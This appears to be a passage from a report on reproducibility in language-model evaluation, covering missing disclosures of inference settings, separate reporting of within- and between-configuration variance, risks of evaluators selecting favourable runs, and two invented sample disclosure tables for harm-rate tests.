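Three quarters of the 9,018 papers linked to code or a project page. Of the 2,257 that didn't, only 820 (36%) named the inference engine. Another 460 papers linked to code repositories that had disappeared or contained no code, and only 180 of these papers named the engine in the text. In total, 1,717 papers, about 19%, provided neither usable code nor the name of the engine.

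Another 1,778 papers linked to code that didn't specify the software it needed. Only 3,860 papers, or 43% of the total, definitely came with such a specification, and some may not have fixed the version numbers. Many published results therefore omit a detail that could matter more than rounding, since hidden engine defaults could change a score by more than 16 points.

Leaderboards and company announcements disclose even less. For *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) built a public database of about 102,000 results that flags missing information. Its reproducibility check requires only a temperature and a maximum answer length, plus three details about the test setup if the model is an agent. Of 50,461 combinations of model, benchmark and metric, 96.5% failed the check. For 180 pairs of model and benchmark, the database had results from both the developer and an outsider.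 The developers' entries contained none of the basic settings, while the outsiders' contained 17% of them on average.

Some of these settings may appear in appendices that are missing from the database, so the true rate of disclosure could be higher. But the check is also lenient. Reuel and colleagues acknowledge that it does not cover the seed, the hardware or determinism, so a result could pass and still be impossible to repeat exactly.

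The database also flags scores from different organisations that differ by more than 5%, which happened in 94 of 181 cases. This check ignores sampling variance. If 5% means five percentage points and W is 0.1, two single runs of the same model on the 30 problems of AIME'24 would trigger the flag more than half the time. Readers need to know the number of runs to tell whether a flagged difference is more than chance variation.

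### Self-hosted models, managed services and routers

What evaluators can disclose depends on how much of the system they control. *The Silent Hyperparameter* gives separate advice for three situations.

Evaluators who run the model themselves should report the engine and its version, the exact weights and number format, the hardware, the decoding settings, the prompt template and any optimisations. Ideally, they should also publish a container that holds the complete software environment.

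Users of a managed service, where a company runs the model, can't see most of this. They should report the provider, the exact model name, the date, every setting they sent, and any version label or fingerprint the service returned. The provider can change the system at any time, so the researchers advise repeating important tests and treating the results as time-dependent.

A router forwards each request to one of several providers. Evaluators who use one should report the router's version and routing policy, which provider and model answered each request, and whether the router used retries or fallbacks. In a safety test, a fallback could replace one model's refusal with another model's harmful answer, and the evaluator would then attribute that answer to the wrong model.

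### A minimum set of fields

The following fields combine this advice with what the two approaches need.

| Field | What it lets a reader do |
|---|---|
| **Claim and test items**, including the system prompt | Decide what the score measures and whether it covers only these items |
| **Exact model**: a hash of the weights or the provider's full model name, plus the number format | Test the same model instead of a compressed or updated version |
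| **Decoding settings**, including penalties and length limits | Draw answers from the same distribution |
| **Seeds**, or a statement that the service offers none | Repeat individual answers, if the arithmetic also repeats |
| **Engine, version, prompt template and optimisations** | Find hidden defaults and rebuild the setup |
| **Hardware, number of GPUs and batch limits** | Match the arithmetic, or judge how far another setup differs |
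| **Determinism**: the conditions, and how the evaluator checked | Decide whether a mismatch is evidence of a change |
| **Dates**, and any fingerprint | Match the result to a version of the service |
| **Grader and its error rate** | Separate the model's behaviour from grading mistakes |
| **Number of items, answers per item and configurations** | Check the error bars |
| **Result for every answer** | Recalculate the score and compare models question by question |
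| **Variation within and between configurations** | Judge whether the result would hold on another setup |
| **Advance plan, discarded runs and changes** | Check whether the evaluator selected a favourable result |

Cankaya's experiments showed that replaying ordinary inference exactly also requires the batch size at every step. Most readers of a benchmark score don't need this information, so evaluators can leave it in the logs.

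An entry such as "temperature zero, deterministic" is inadequate because it doesn't state the conditions under which outputs repeat. A reported standard deviation of zero may mean that the evaluator repeated one seed in a deterministic mode, used greedy decoding on a server with little other traffic, or tested a model that always solves the same questions. Readers can tell which from the fields for seeds and decoding settings.

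### Why one figure for variation is not enough

*The Silent Hyperparameter* recommends reporting variation within an inference engine separately from differences between engines, because averaging repeated runs reduces only the noise within an engine. Differences caused by any other change of configuration should be reported separately for the same reason.

Suppose runs on one configuration have a standard deviation of 1 point, and the configurations' true averages have a standard deviation of 1.5 points. An evaluator runs the test four times on each of five configurations and reports a standard deviation of 1.7 points across the 20 scores. A reader who treats them as 20 independent runs would calculate a standard error of 1.7/√20, or about 0.4 points. The correct standard error for an average over such configurations is √(1²/20 + 1.5²/5), or about 0.7 points.

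A reader who sees only the combined figure can't discover the mistake or tell that more runs on the same five configurations would hardly help. Separate figures also suit readers with different questions. A customer of one service needs that service's score and the variation within it, while a researcher describing the model in general needs both figures.

### How a favourable run can survive either method

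An evaluator can run a deterministic test with 20 seeds and publish only the best result. On 500 questions with W at 0.1, the best of 20 runs averages about 2.6 points above the model's true score on those questions. Anyone with the right configuration can then reproduce the published answers bit for bit, which makes the inflated score look more trustworthy.

Repeated sampling also lets evaluators report only favorable results. A model that gives harmful answers 1% of the time has a 5% chance of producing none in 300 samples. If an evaluator restarts the test after every failure and reports only a set with no harmful answers, the chance of getting such a set within ten attempts is about 40%. The published claim that the harm rate is below 1% with 95% confidence would then be wrong, even though every reported answer is genuine.

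Stopping early can also mislead. Suppose an evaluator compares two equally good models, tests for a statistically significant difference after each of five equal batches, and stops when one appears. With each test at the usual 5% level, the chance of a false finding rises to about 14%.

Evaluators can avoid selecting favorable runs by fixing the seeds, the number of runs and the stopping rule before they start. Naming seeds 1 to 20 isn't enough if they have already tried those seeds privately, so it is better to register the plan and then derive the seeds from a public random number, such as the next lottery draw. They can still stop early if the plan specifies a statistical method that accounts for repeated looks at the results.

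The plan should also name the configuration for the main result. Yuan and colleagues found that scores under greedy decoding changed with the batch size and number of GPUs, so an evaluator could try several configurations and report the best score without changing a seed.

Debugging can unintentionally bias a result. The International Network sensibly advises evaluators to compare early results with published scores and investigate large discrepancies. But if they look for bugs only when a score seems too low, they will leave in errors that raise scores. The plan should therefore describe the checks that every run must pass, and the evaluator should list every run that failed them.

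The network's guide describes preregistration as best practice, and Reuel and colleagues' database has a field for a link to a registered plan. None of its 635 benchmarks has one. That may partly reflect how new the field is, but it leaves readers with no easy way to check the results for selection.

### A sample disclosure for a self-hosted safety test

The models and figures in both samples are invented.

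| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | How often Example-8B gives a harmful answer to 300 fixed requests, with no system prompt |
| **Model** | Example-8B-Instruct, published weights in BF16; hash attached |
| **Software** | vLLM 0.13.0 in a public container; the model's own prompt template; prefix caching off |
| **Configurations** | A: one H100 GPU, batch-invariant mode. B: one H100, ordinary kernels. C: one A100, ordinary kernels. At most 64 requests at once on each |
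| **Decoding** | Temperature 0.7, top-p 1, no repetition penalty, at most 2,048 tokens |
| **Dates** | 9 to 13 November 2026 |
| **Runs and seeds** | 10 answers per request on each configuration, 9,000 in all; 30 seeds from a lottery draw held after registration, 10 for each configuration |
| **Grading** | An open-weight grader in deterministic mode; people then read every flagged answer and 600 others, and found no harm in the 600 |
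| **Determinism** | A second run of all 3,000 answers on A, under a different load, gave identical text. This applies to the same weights, software, settings, GPU type and number of GPUs. No claim for B or C |
| **Main result (A)** | 120 of 3,000 answers harmful, or 4.0%. The 95% interval is 3.4% to 4.6% for these requests and 2.8% to 5.2% for similar ones |
| **Variation within configurations** | Standard error of 0.32 points for each configuration, on these requests |
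| **Variation between configurations** | B: 3.8%, a difference from A of −0.2 points (−1.1 to 0.7). C: 4.3%, a difference of 0.3 points (−0.6 to 1.2) |
| **Plan** | Registered on 2 November, with A as the main result and no early stopping |
| **Changes and discarded runs** | C crashed after 412 answers. The evaluator restarted it with the same seeds, as the plan required, and kept the partial log |
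| **Files** | Public: test code, commit hash, requests, a label for every answer and hashes of the answers. For auditors: the harmful texts |

A second evaluator could rerun configuration A and compare hashes, or draw new seeds and check whether the harm rate is similar. The results for B and C show that the deterministic mode is unlikely to understate the harm rate by much more than a percentage point on these requests.

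### A sample disclosure for a closed API

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Claim** | How often the example-large service gave a harmful answer to 300 fixed requests on the dates below, with no system prompt |
| **Provider and model** | ExampleAI's own API, without a router; model name example-large-2026-10-01 |
| **Dates** | Round 1: 2 to 6 November 2026. Round 2: 23 to 27 November 2026. Requests spread evenly over day and night |
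| **Settings sent** | Temperature 1, medium reasoning effort, at most 4,096 tokens; provider's defaults for the rest |
| **Seed** | The service offers none |
| **Fingerprint** | One label throughout round 1 and another throughout round 2; both in the log |
| **Engine, hardware, number format and batch size** | Unknown |
| **Determinism** | No claim |
| **Runs** | 10 answers per request in each round, 6,000 in all |
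| **Errors and filters** | 14 server errors, each followed by one successful retry. The provider's filter blocked 212 requests, which count as harmless |
| **Grading** | An open-weight grader in deterministic mode; people then read every flagged answer and 3,000 others, and found no harm in the 3,000 |
| **Result** | Round 1: 36 of 3,000 answers harmful, or 1.2%. The 95% interval is 0.8% to 1.6% for these requests and 0.6% to 1.8% for similar ones. Round 2: 41 of 3,000, or 1.4% |
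| **Variation within rounds** | Standard error of 0.18 points for each round, on these requests |
| **Variation between rounds** | 0.2 points (−0.3 to 0.7) |
| **Plan** | Registered on 26 October, with round 1 as the main result and no early stopping |
| **Changes and discarded runs** | None |
| **Files** | Public: test code, commit hash, requests, settings, times and a label for every answer. For auditors: the full answers |

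Nobody can replay these answers without the provider's help, but another evaluator can check the rate of harmful answers. If a repeat of round 1 gave 50 harmful answers in 3,000, sampling alone could still explain the difference from the original count. The two rounds represent two configurations because the fingerprint changed between them, although the evaluator can't know what else changed.

The human check is larger here because harmful answers are rarer. If reviewers found no harm in 600 unflagged answers, up to 0.5% of all unflagged answers could still be harmful. That would raise a harm rate of 4% by about an eighth, but a rate of 1.2% by about two fifths. If they found no harm in 3,000 answers, the limit would fall to 0.1%.

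### What a provider may give only to an auditor

A provider has legitimate reasons to keep some of the unknown entries in the second sample private. Batch sizes reveal how busy the provider's servers are. The parallel layout and the number of GPUs per model help competitors estimate its costs, and custom kernels may be trade secrets. The exact rules of a safety filter could help people evade it. The public doesn't need these details to interpret a harm rate, though an auditor may need all of them for an exact replay.

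The case for publishing is stronger for details that affect what users receive, such as the model version, default settings, update dates, and whether a filter or fallback model can replace an answer. These details also include the number format, because compressing a model can change its behaviour. A provider that won't name the format should at least say whether the version evaluators tested uses the same one as the version customers get.

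If some details remain private, the auditor should publish what they checked, how many records they replayed and how many failed to match. The provider can also publish a hash of the private configuration record on the day of the test, so that any later change to the record can be detected. It should add a long random string to the record before hashing it. Otherwise, outsiders could guess a short record, such as a GPU type and a batch size, by hashing every likely combination until one matched.
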